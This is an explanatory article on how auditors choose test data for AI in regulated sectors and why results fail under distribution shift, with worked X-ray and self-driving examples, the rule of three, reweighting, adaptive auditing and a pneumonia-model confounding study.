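# Test data selection and out-of-distribution failure in audits of AI in regulated sectors

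## What an audit's test data can stand for

Hospitals, carmakers, employers and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) for decisions that governments regulate, such as which scan a radiologist reads first, when a car brakes, and who gets an interview or a loan. An audit of such a system is a structured check against stated criteria, and many audits center on a test. The auditor runs the system on a test set, which is a set of cases whose right answers are already known, and counts the errors. The test set is a small sample of the cases the system will handle in use, and the error rate holds only for cases like those in the sample. Test data selection is the choice of these cases. An out-of-distribution failure is an error on a kind of case that was absent, or nearly absent, from the data used to train the system or the data used to audit it.

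### Who audits, and at what stage

People use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, describes a qualified party who examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that others can rely on them. Aerospace certification has stricter conditions for an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists three: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the possible fault, so a possible fault of the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. Many so-called AI audits lack independent external auditors. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents in the paper's review of system-level AI audits proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

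Four parties audit AI products, if auditing includes a company's checks on its own product. The maker tests the product before selling it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that the maker's internal teams have the deepest access, including to the training data and the model's inner workings. A regulator, or in the EU a notified body (an outside organisation that assesses products against EU rules), may examine the maker's evidence before the product reaches the market and the product's logs afterwards. The buyer, such as a hospital, can test the product on its own records before relying on it, and again once it is in use. Researchers and civil-society groups mostly audit after deployment and see only the product's inputs and outputs.

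Internal auditors have the best access, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the public does not regard their audits as credible or independent. The parties also differ in what they can do about a bad result. According to *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), a developer can retrain the model or move its decision threshold, while a hospital can only add human oversight, restrict the use or withdraw the product.

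An auditor has to know the product's intended use, meaning the task, users, population and setting for which the maker sells it or a regulator authorises it. Liu and colleagues give the example of software that detects hip fractures, whose intended-use statement also includes the next steps in care, such as admission under the orthopaedic team and further imaging if needed. The corresponding term in EU law is "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines as the use the maker specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. For automated vehicles, the closest equivalent is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself.

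### An invented product, and how to score it

Suppose a company sells software that triages chest X-rays. The software scores each image for the likelihood of an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung, and moves every image above a set score to the top of the radiologist's list. The company has tested it on 1,000 images from two city hospitals. Five of those images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients who cannot get to the X-ray room. The company then sells the software to a clinic where 60% of images come from portable machines.

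The test distribution is the mix of cases from which the company drew its images, including how common each kind is. Here, that mix is the output of two city X-ray departments. The deployment distribution is the mix that the software processes in use, here the clinic's. If the stated intended use is "chest X-rays of adults", the clinic falls within it, but most of the clinic's images are of a kind that the company hardly tested. The 1,000 images may well be a representative sample of the two hospitals' X-rays but a poor sample of the clinic's. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the deployment distribution as part of the claim, so a statement that a system performs well is incomplete until it names the users, environments and conditions, and anyone who extends it beyond those needs more evidence.

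Two numbers describe the software's errors at a given cut-off score. Sensitivity is the share of images with an urgent finding that the software flags, and specificity is the share of images without one that it does not flag. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the software flags more images of both kinds. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead when the finding is rare. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition.

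AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) as the cut-off moves. AUROC equals the probability that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, AUROC can hide a practical failure. If portable machines raised the score of every image by the same amount, the order of the portable images and their AUROC would stay the same, but false alarms would increase at the old cut-off. McKinney and colleagues advise giving sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off fixed in advance precedence over AUROC when users see only a yes or a no.

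### Unfamiliar to the model, unexamined by the audit

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes cases that are absent from, or very rare in, a reference distribution, so the term is unclear unless that distribution is named. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars on the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to work in, so the maker has not promised that the detector will recognize it. The maker's promise does cover a rare sign that is inside the ODD but appears in only a few training images, even though the model may never have learned it.

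Machine-learning researchers usually judge whether a case is out-of-distribution by comparing it with the training data. A case outside the training distribution is unfamiliar. An auditor also has to consider the test distribution, and a case outside that one is unexamined. A case can have either property, both or neither. The X-ray software can illustrate all four combinations, assuming that its training images, like its test images, came almost entirely from fixed machines.

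| | Test set holds such cases | Test set holds few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data held such cases** | Images from the city hospitals' fixed machines. Errors are probably few, and the auditor has measured them. | Images of very old patients, if a geriatric hospital supplied training images but no test images. Errors may be few, but the audit offers no evidence of it. |
| **Training data held few or none** | Images from a new brand of fixed machine that the auditor added on purpose. Errors are more likely, and the auditor counts them. | Images from portable machines. Errors are more likely, and the auditor sees almost none of them. |

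Auditors deliberately test a system on unfamiliar cases through external validation, which uses data from a place, period or population that the maker did not use to build it. For chest X-rays, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) used one public collection, CheXpert, for training and ordinary testing, and a random 25,000 images from another, MIMIC-CXR, as the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. The two collections differ in scanners, location and the mix of labels. Those 25,000 images were OOD relative to the training data, but the study still examined them.

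The portable images are dangerous because they are scarce in both the training data and the test data. Liu and colleagues describe a model's output as less predictable the further an input lies from the training data, so errors tend to be more common on such images. Yet the published error rate weights each kind of case by its frequency in the test set, and with five portable images in 1,000, even complete failure on them would change the rate by only half a percentage point. The same cases tend to be missing from both datasets because makers often draw both from one pool, and Hodge and colleagues observe that cost, danger and rarity keep the same cases out of each. A model can therefore have a good overall error rate but a bad one for a subgroup, a set of cases that share some feature such as the type of machine. Liu and colleagues call this "hidden stratification".

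The audit doesn't show whether the software fails on portable images, and a buyer who reads only the overall figure cannot tell that the question is open. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that some models are naturally robust to some variations, and that it may be unclear beforehand which variations matter.

It can also be hard to tell what a model has already seen. McKinney and colleagues point out that makers of large language models often do not disclose the huge bodies of text their models learn from. A test set may then suffer from contamination, meaning that the test cases, or close copies of them, were in the training data, so the model scores well on cases that only look new. *OODBench* (2026) is a set of unusual images for testing models that handle both pictures and text. To support its claim that the images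 are out-of-distribution (OOD), it estimated, at 95% confidence, that for at least 90% of open-source models the overlap in content between the training data and these images is no more than 5%. An outside auditor can seldom repeat such a check on a closed commercial model. Liu and colleagues rank access to the complete training data as a low priority, because errors on it are a poor guide to errors in use. They instead ask the developer for a datasheet describing the data. If the datasheet shows that a group is under-represented, the auditor can add cases from that group to the test.

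### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift here is a difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution. In what follows, *x* is the input (an image, a patient's record, a camera frame) and *y* is the correct answer. The standard kinds of shift differ in which probabilities change and which stay fixed, and that determines how much of an audit's result still holds in deployment. The medical examples below come from Butler and colleagues and the night-driving one from Hodge and colleagues; the other two road examples are invented.

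| What changes | Medical example | Road example | What carries over from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs: p(*x*) changes, p(*y* given *x*) does not ("covariate shift") | A model built on younger patients meets older ones | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night | The error rate for each kind of input, if the test set held enough of that kind |
| How common each outcome is: p(*y*) changes, p(*x* given *y*) does not ("label shift") | A disease is more common at one hospital than at another, with the same symptoms | A pedestrian detector moves from motorways to city streets, where more frames contain a pedestrian | Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC |
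| How inputs relate to outcomes: p(*y* given *x*) changes, p(*x*) does not ("concept shift") | Doctors replace the Sepsis-2 definition with Sepsis-3, so the same record may get a different label | A government lowers the speed limit on unsigned streets, which look as they did before | Little, until someone relabels the cases |

Label shift, a change in how common each outcome is, can make a system's alarms less reliable even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the disease, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so one alarm in twelve is correct.

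Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. Butler and colleagues say that mixtures are more common than not in healthcare, and the portable machines would be an example. Their images look different, the patients who need them are probably sicker, and the same disease may appear differently in the images, which Butler and colleagues count as a separate kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for the United States and imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected.

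The right repair also depends on the kind of shift. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that works in the hospital that built it and fails in another. Investigators see that the inputs differ and apply the usual correction for covariate shift, giving more weight to cases in the old data that resemble the new hospital's. This barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements. An auditor who reweights old test results to fit a new site also assumes that each kind of case behaves there as it did in the test.

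Shifts also arise at a single site over time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines "data drift" in its glossary as a change over time in the inputs that a deployed model receives. The causes it lists include patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods.

### Where test cases come from

Before a product is on sale, it has no deployment distribution to sample. Auditors work with the data they can get, most of which was collected for some other purpose.

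- Public research sets exist so that researchers can compare methods on the same cases. Two of the three eye-image collections in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* came from contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.
- The maker's own records come from building and running the product. Lin and colleagues list the usual purposes of such operational data as monitoring, compliance, debugging and the investigation of incidents.
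- Commercial data for purchase often began as a by-product of business. Insurance claims are a common type in medicine, and hospitals and insurers compile them for billing and payment.
- The user's local records, such as a clinic's scans or a bank's loan accounts, exist to treat patients or to manage customers.
- Engineers produce synthetic or simulated cases to fill gaps. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, recommend them for creating particular test scenarios, and Hodge and colleagues for conditions at the edge of an ODD, where collecting real data is expensive or impossible.

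Data collected for another purpose can still be used in an audit, but that purpose determines which cases were included and what was recorded about them. Adel and colleagues separate the question "is the data right?", which is about errors and missing values, from "is it the right data?", which is about fitness for the task. A dataset with no errors or gaps can still be unfit for the task. A billing record, for example, shows what someone charged for, which may not be what the patient had. A public mammography collection with images from six scanner models can reveal differences among those six but cannot show how a seventh would differ. The FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) endorses no type of routinely collected data over another and calls for assessing whether the data are relevant and reliable for the particular decision.

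Each source of test data has a typical weakness. Public sets are the most exposed to contamination. McKinney and colleagues warn that published case reports and released benchmarks can end up in training text. Simulated cases contain only what an engineer thought of. Local records come closest to the deployment distribution but often lack a confirmed answer for each case. Liu and colleagues note that hospitals do not routinely collect confirmed answers in live use, and that auditors must then rely on weaker signals such as adverse-event registers and user feedback.

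What test data can stand for also depends on how the auditor picks cases from a source. A stress test uses cases chosen because they are likely to cause errors, regardless of how often such cases occur in use. It is good at finding failures but cannot be used to estimate how often they will occur. McKinney and colleagues suggest consecutive selection, which means taking every eligible patient in order of arrival, to capture the real range of disease, including the equivocal presentations that textbooks leave out. In the invented clinic, 500 consecutive chest X-rays would include about 300 from portable machines.

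## What a finite test can prove

An overall error rate can be broken down by subgroup. If the subgroups do not overlap, it is each subgroup's share of the cases times its error rate, added up:

overall error = (share₁ × error₁) + (share₂ × error₂) + …

Suppose the hypothetical X-ray software is wrong on 5% of images from fixed machines and 40% from portable ones.

| | Error rate | Share of the company's test images | Share of the clinic's images |
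|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machines | 5% | 99.5% | 40% |
| Portable machines | 40% | 0.5% | 60% |
| **Overall error** | | **5.2%** | **26%** |

The test figure is 0.995 × 5% + 0.005 × 40%, and the clinic's is 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 40%. The software and its error rate on each kind of image are the same in both places, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from the proportions of the two kinds.

The company could easily miss the problem. It should expect two errors among its five portable images, which would hardly stand out in a total of about 52 errors. If the five images are independent, the software has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of getting them all right. An analyst who separated the portable images and found two errors in five would get a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of 5% to 85%, which is too wide to be informative.

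The 95% confidence interval around the overall error rate doesn't reveal the problem either. For 52 errors in 1,000 images, it runs from about 4% to 7%, far below the clinic's 26%. The interval accounts only for chance in which images were drawn from the two city hospitals. With 100,000 images from the same hospitals, the company would know the error rate there very precisely but still know little about the rate at the clinic.

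Averages over real products vary in the same way. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis in several US cities with human driving in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall, but 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and counted 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The earlier figure may have been due to chance, or it may reflect minor crashes that the injury count leaves out.

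### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Auditors often have to estimate how common a failure is when it never occurred in the test. If the true failure rate is *p*, one case passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the largest *p* at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance, so the auditor solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*.

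*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. The rule works for *n* above 30. For the X-ray software, 1,000 images without an error would put the upper limit at 0.3%. Five portable images without an error are too few for the rule, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%.

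To show that the error rate on portable images is below 5%, the company would need 59 of them without an error. If it kept sampling at random from the city hospitals, where one image in 200 is portable, it would have to label about 12,000 images to collect that many. Even a product with a true error rate of 2% on portable images would have only a 30% chance of processing 59 without an error.

Some statisticians object that the rule uses only the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an analyst usually knows something relevant beforehand and should include it, and that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when used in a later decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. An auditor who bounds ten subgroups separately and adds up the weighted limits gets a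 figure well above a true 95% limit for the whole.

The best-known application is to road deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only about 4 million miles.

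A clean run is the best case. To estimate a fatality rate of 1.09 to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculated, a developer would have to observe 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The 275 million also depends on choices that statistics cannot settle:

- The human benchmark moves. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the requirement falls to about 224 million miles.
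- A regulator may want more than parity. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets the target at half the human rate, doubles the result as a safety factor, and arrives at about 844 million miles.
- The confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for vehicle components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough.

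By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock had called for ten years earlier. It reports a statistically significant 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse, but says the mileage is still too low for a significant result on deaths alone. A single death in the count would raise Kalra and Paddock's requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also pools miles from many software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each, so the total covers a series of systems, not just the current one.

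The argument is older than automated cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock had not mentioned two aerospace papers that preceded theirs by almost 25 years. Phil Koopman, another engineer on the list, called their report dated because later work had explored the limits of such a calculation.

### The shared-distribution assumption, and reweighting

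The most important limit of the rule of three, as of an ordinary confidence interval, is that it assumes the test cases and the cases in use are independent draws from one distribution. The test cases are not independent if the 1,000 X-rays come from 200 patients with five images each, because five images of one chest give an auditor less information than five images of different chests. The clinic's X-rays also come from a different distribution than the test X-rays. Similarly, Quartz (2026) reported analysts' observation that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. No number of further miles on those roads can bound the crash rate on an unmapped mountain pass.

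An auditor who knows how the two distributions differ can sometimes correct for it. The method is to weight each test case by how much more common its kind is in deployment than in the test:

estimated error in use = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) × errorᵢ, where *w*(*x*) = p(*x*) in deployment ÷ p(*x*) in the test

Here errorᵢ is 1 if the system got case *i* wrong and 0 otherwise. For the clinic, each portable image gets a weight of 0.60/0.005 = 120, and each fixed-machine image a weight of 0.40/0.995, about 0.4. If the test produced 50 errors on fixed images and two on portable ones, the weighted estimate is (50 × 0.4 + 2 × 120)/1,000, or 26%, which is the clinic's true rate.

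The estimate came out right because the number of portable errors happened to match its expected value. One portable error would have given an estimate of 14%, three would have given 38%, and none, which had an 8% chance of happening, would have given 2%. The company labelled 1,000 images, but by a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, they are about as informative for a question about the clinic as 14 images drawn at random from the clinic.

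If the test set has no portable images, the method fails because their weight would be 0.60 divided by zero. The auditor's software may reweight the fixed-machine images and return about 5% without reporting an error. But the auditor can conclude only that 40% of the clinic's images have an error rate near 5%. The rest could have any error rate, so the clinic's overall rate lies somewhere between 2% and 62%. The method requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that every kind of case that occurs in deployment must also occur in the test.

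Reweighting's second condition is that a given input has the same right answer in both places. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, include this condition in the definition of the problem. The hypothetical sepsis model did not meet it, so reweighting barely helped.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers shows what the method can and cannot adjust for with real data. Crash rates differ from one part of a city to another, so Waymo weights the human benchmark by the miles its own cars drive in each area. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo does not adjust for snow either, since the cities get almost none and neither dataset includes it.

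### A bound on error under shift

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) derived limits on how much worse a classifier can do when the distribution changes. They were studying models trained in one setting and used in another, but the limits apply to any classifier of the type they considered, so an auditor can treat the first setting as the test distribution and the second as the deployment distribution.

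Their first theorem limits the error in use to the sum of three terms: the error on the test distribution, a distance between the two distributions of inputs, and the difference between the two rules that assign right answers. In *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides, Tian (2024) labels the counterparts of the second and third terms in a similar bound "covariate shift" and "posterior drift"; the latter is the concept shift described earlier. The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. For the X-ray software, that set is the portable images, with probabilities of 60% and 0.5%, so the distance is 1.19. The theorem then limits the clinic's error to 5% plus 119%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

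Ben-David and colleagues had two complaints about this distance. No one can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that could never affect the classifiers under study. Their second theorem replaces it with a distance tied to a particular class of models. With a chosen probability 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

error in use ≤ error on the test distribution + ½ × divergence + sampling allowance + λ

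| Term | Meaning | What an auditor needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the test distribution | How often the model is wrong on cases like those in the test | Test cases with right answers |
| ½ × divergence | The largest gap, between test and deployment, in how often two models from the class disagree with each other | Inputs from both places, without right answers |
| Sampling allowance | A margin for estimating the divergence from finite samples: 4 × √[(2*d* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ))/*m*], where *m* is the number of inputs from each place and *d* measures how flexible the class is | The values of *m* and *d* |
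| λ | The lowest total error, summed over both distributions, that any single model in the class can reach | Cases with right answers from both places |

An auditor can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the city hospitals' images from the clinic's. The more accurate the classifier is, the larger the divergence. For most classes of classifier, finding the best one takes too much computation, so auditors must use an approximation.

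The test set supplies only the first of the four terms. Estimating the divergence requires images from the clinic, but not diagnoses. Estimating λ also requires diagnoses from the clinic, and an auditor who had enough of them could measure the error there directly, without the theorem. Anyone who estimates accuracy in use without labels has to assume something in place of λ.

The theorem is of little use for calculating error bounds for modern systems. For a class of models with *d* = 1,000, far less flexible than today's neural networks, and a million unlabelled images from each site, the sampling allowance alone is 68 percentage points at 95% confidence. A large bound also does not mean that the software will fail, since a model may cope well with both sites even if their images are easy to tell apart. The theorem is more useful as a list of conditions for a test result to carry over: a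 low test error, inputs from the two sites that the relevant models cannot distinguish, and some single model that could do well at both.

### An auditor who searches

So far the auditor has drawn a test set and then counted errors, but many auditors try a few cases first and choose the next ones where the system does badly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an audit can establish. Expert judgement of each answer is expensive, so practitioners often use only 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way what to add and when to stop. Ordinary significance tests are not valid when used this way, because an auditor who rechecks the result after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant is certain to find a "failure" eventually in a system that has none.

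Zhou and colleagues start with a minimum score, *q*, and a minimum subgroup size, ε. They define a failure mode as any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction ε of all cases and on which the system's average score is below *q*. They then give the auditor two hypotheses to test.

- **The model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. An auditor who rejects it has shown that the system is not robust.
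- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that the auditor's own search will reach a failure mode within a budget of *m* cases and stay on failing subgroups from then on. An auditor who rejects it has shown that the system passed this particular audit.

The minimum size matters because whether a group of images reaches it depends on the distribution. Zhou and colleagues used 5% in their experiments. Portable machines produce 0.5% of the images at the city hospitals, so those images are too few to count as a failure mode, even if the software gets every one wrong. At the clinic, portable machines produce 60% of the images. An auditor using the same settings could therefore correctly pass the software at the hospitals and fail it at the clinic.

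To test the model's null hypothesis, the auditor bets against the system with an imaginary stake of 1. Suppose *q* is 0.85 and the auditor bets that the software's true score on portable images is only 0.60. Each wrong answer then multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, about 2.7, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, about 0.7. If the software scores 0.85 on these images, the auditor breaks even on average, and if it scores higher, the auditor loses on average. So when there is no failure mode, the auditor cannot expect a profit however they choose the cases, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

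That guarantee holds however the auditor picks cases and whenever the auditor stops, which is why Zhou and colleagues call the method "anytime-valid". If the software gets 40% of portable images wrong, an auditor who bets on portable images from the start will reach a stake of 20 after about 20 images on average. In more elaborate versions, the auditor can adjust the bet to the failure rate seen so far, and can also spread the stake over many possible starting points to keep some in reserve while still learning where the software fails.

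A pass takes longer to establish than a failure. The auditor could still find a failure until the budget of *m* cases runs out, and Zhou and colleagues prove that before then no valid test can correctly declare a pass at a higher rate than it would wrongly declare one. From case *m* onwards, the auditor makes the opposite bet, that the chosen subgroups score above *q*, and the system passes if this stake reaches 20.

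Such a pass describes one search. It certifies the whole system only if, whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices would eventually settle on subgroups that score below *q*. This condition is demanding, but random sampling combined with a model that learns where the errors are can meet it, as can several more efficient methods. When a search meets it, passing becomes equivalent to having no failure mode as the budget grows without limit. The theorem concerns that limit and gives no finite number of cases after which an auditor can call a system robust.

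### Planted failures, and audits that missed them

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on systems with faults they had planted. They took 448 questions from GPQA, a public set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and assigned each question a probability of a correct answer instead of running a real model. Biology and physics stayed at or above the 85% threshold in every version. Chemistry scored 25–40% in the version with a large fault, 50–75% with a medium one, 60–77% with a small one and 92–96% with none. The researchers ran each kind of audit 100 times with up to 250 questions.

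Two of the auditors fixed their plans in advance. One sampled evenly across known subgroups, and the other based its plan on 30 extra labelled questions, which it used to learn where errors were likely. The adaptive auditors retrained a small error predictor after every answer and drew the next question from wherever it predicted the worst scores. For comparison, an "oracle" auditor knew exactly where the fault was.

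The adaptive auditors found the faults much more often than the auditors with fixed plans, and the oracle sometimes needed only 15 to 25 questions. In the version without a fault, every method passed the system at a high rate, but the adaptive auditors took longer. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a good sign, because a system should have to answer more questions to pass a stronger auditor.

The finding most relevant to regulated products is that the fixed plans had so little power to find the faults that they frequently passed faulty systems. The systems had indeed passed those audits, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers may take a pass as evidence of robustness. They link this danger to an existing worry that badly designed adversarial testing is "security theater". Averaging partly explains how faulty systems pass. If a system scores 70% on chemistry and 94% on the other two subjects,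 an auditor who samples the three evenly will see an average of 86%, which is above the threshold.

All the planted weak questions belonged to one subject, and a program that compares texts can pick out chemistry questions fairly easily. Real failures may be more scattered and harder to find. Zhou and colleagues tested only automated auditors, and they cannot yet measure how good a given auditor is, although the meaning of a pass depends on it.

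A second experiment used a working medical pipeline, built on a large language model, that extracts social information from hospital notes, such as a patient's housing, drug use and family contacts. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline's output matched their annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate for individual categories ranged from 58%, on whether a patient was high priority, to 100%. The average was above the 83% minimum, but 11 of the 28 categories were below it. The best adaptive method concentrated on the weak categories and needed fewer annotated cases to find that the system was not robust than any other method, except one in which the auditor already knew where the system was weak.

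### A representative sample or a stress test

An adaptive search is a kind of stress test, so it cannot estimate average performance, and Zhou and colleagues add that it cannot estimate performance on a given subgroup either. If an adaptive auditor sees the X-ray software fail on 12 of 40 images, the 30% failure rate depends as much on which images the auditor chose as on the software. If auditors write or generate the cases themselves, even a result with no failures applies only to the mix of cases they produced.

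Waymo's tests on past crashes have the same limitation. The company reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are strong results on the cases that matter most, but they don't include a crash rate per mile or cover crashes that only an automated car would cause.

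A representative sample gives an average with a known margin of error, but it is a slow way to find rare failures. By the rule of three, a random sample of *n* cases has a 5% chance of containing no example of a kind that makes up 3/*n* of the population. A sample of 1,000 images, for instance, has a 5% chance of missing a kind that makes up three in every thousand. Even if the sample includes one or two examples, that is too few to measure the error rate on them, as the five portable X-rays showed.

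If the auditor already knows which subgroups matter, one test can estimate error rates for both the clinic and the city hospitals. The company could test 500 fixed-machine images and 500 portable ones, each drawn at random within its type, and report the two error rates separately. Any buyer could then weight those rates by its own shares of fixed-machine and portable images. The clinic's estimated error rate would be 26%, give or take 2.7 percentage points, which is as precise as an estimate from 1,000 images drawn at random from the clinic. The estimate for the city hospitals, which the company already serves, would be slightly less precise than with a purely random sample: 5.2%, give or take 1.9 points instead of 1.4.

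## Experiments that change the test data and hold the model fixed

In the invented example, the X-ray software's error rate rose from 5% to 26% although the software hadn't changed. Researchers have produced similar differences with real models by testing one model on several sets of cases. Because the model stays the same, any difference beyond chance must come from the cases or how they were labelled. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used models that are now outdated, but each isolates a different reason why a good test result may not hold for other cases.

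### A score that came partly from the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each network on held-out images from all three sources. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

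| Trained on | Scored on NIH | Scored on Mount Sinai | Scored on both, pooled | Scored on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, slightly above its 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and well above its 0.733 on the NIH's. Only its score on the two hospitals' pooled images was much higher, at 0.931. Pooling can raise the score because AUROC compares every positive case with every negative case. At these pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and a model can rank such a pair correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients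 only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and the rule scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right differed between hospitals. Removing them would not have hidden the source, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify it.

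To isolate the effect, the researchers built five training cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. The network did better on the pooled test as the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, but it did not improve in Indiana. It is less certain that the imbalance made the network worse there, because Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

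An auditor who saw only the pooled score would greatly overestimate how useful the network was. At a cut-off that caught 95% of pneumonias, its specificity was 71% on the pooled test set, but 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at both the NIH and Indiana. Scoring each hospital separately would have exposed the problem without any outside data.

The same mechanism can operate within a single hospital, and a separate score for each hospital can hide it. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

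The labels are a weak point of the study. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an image as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which the other sources did less often. Some of the change in the model's performance between hospitals may therefore come from this difference in labelling.

### A subgroup that nobody had labelled

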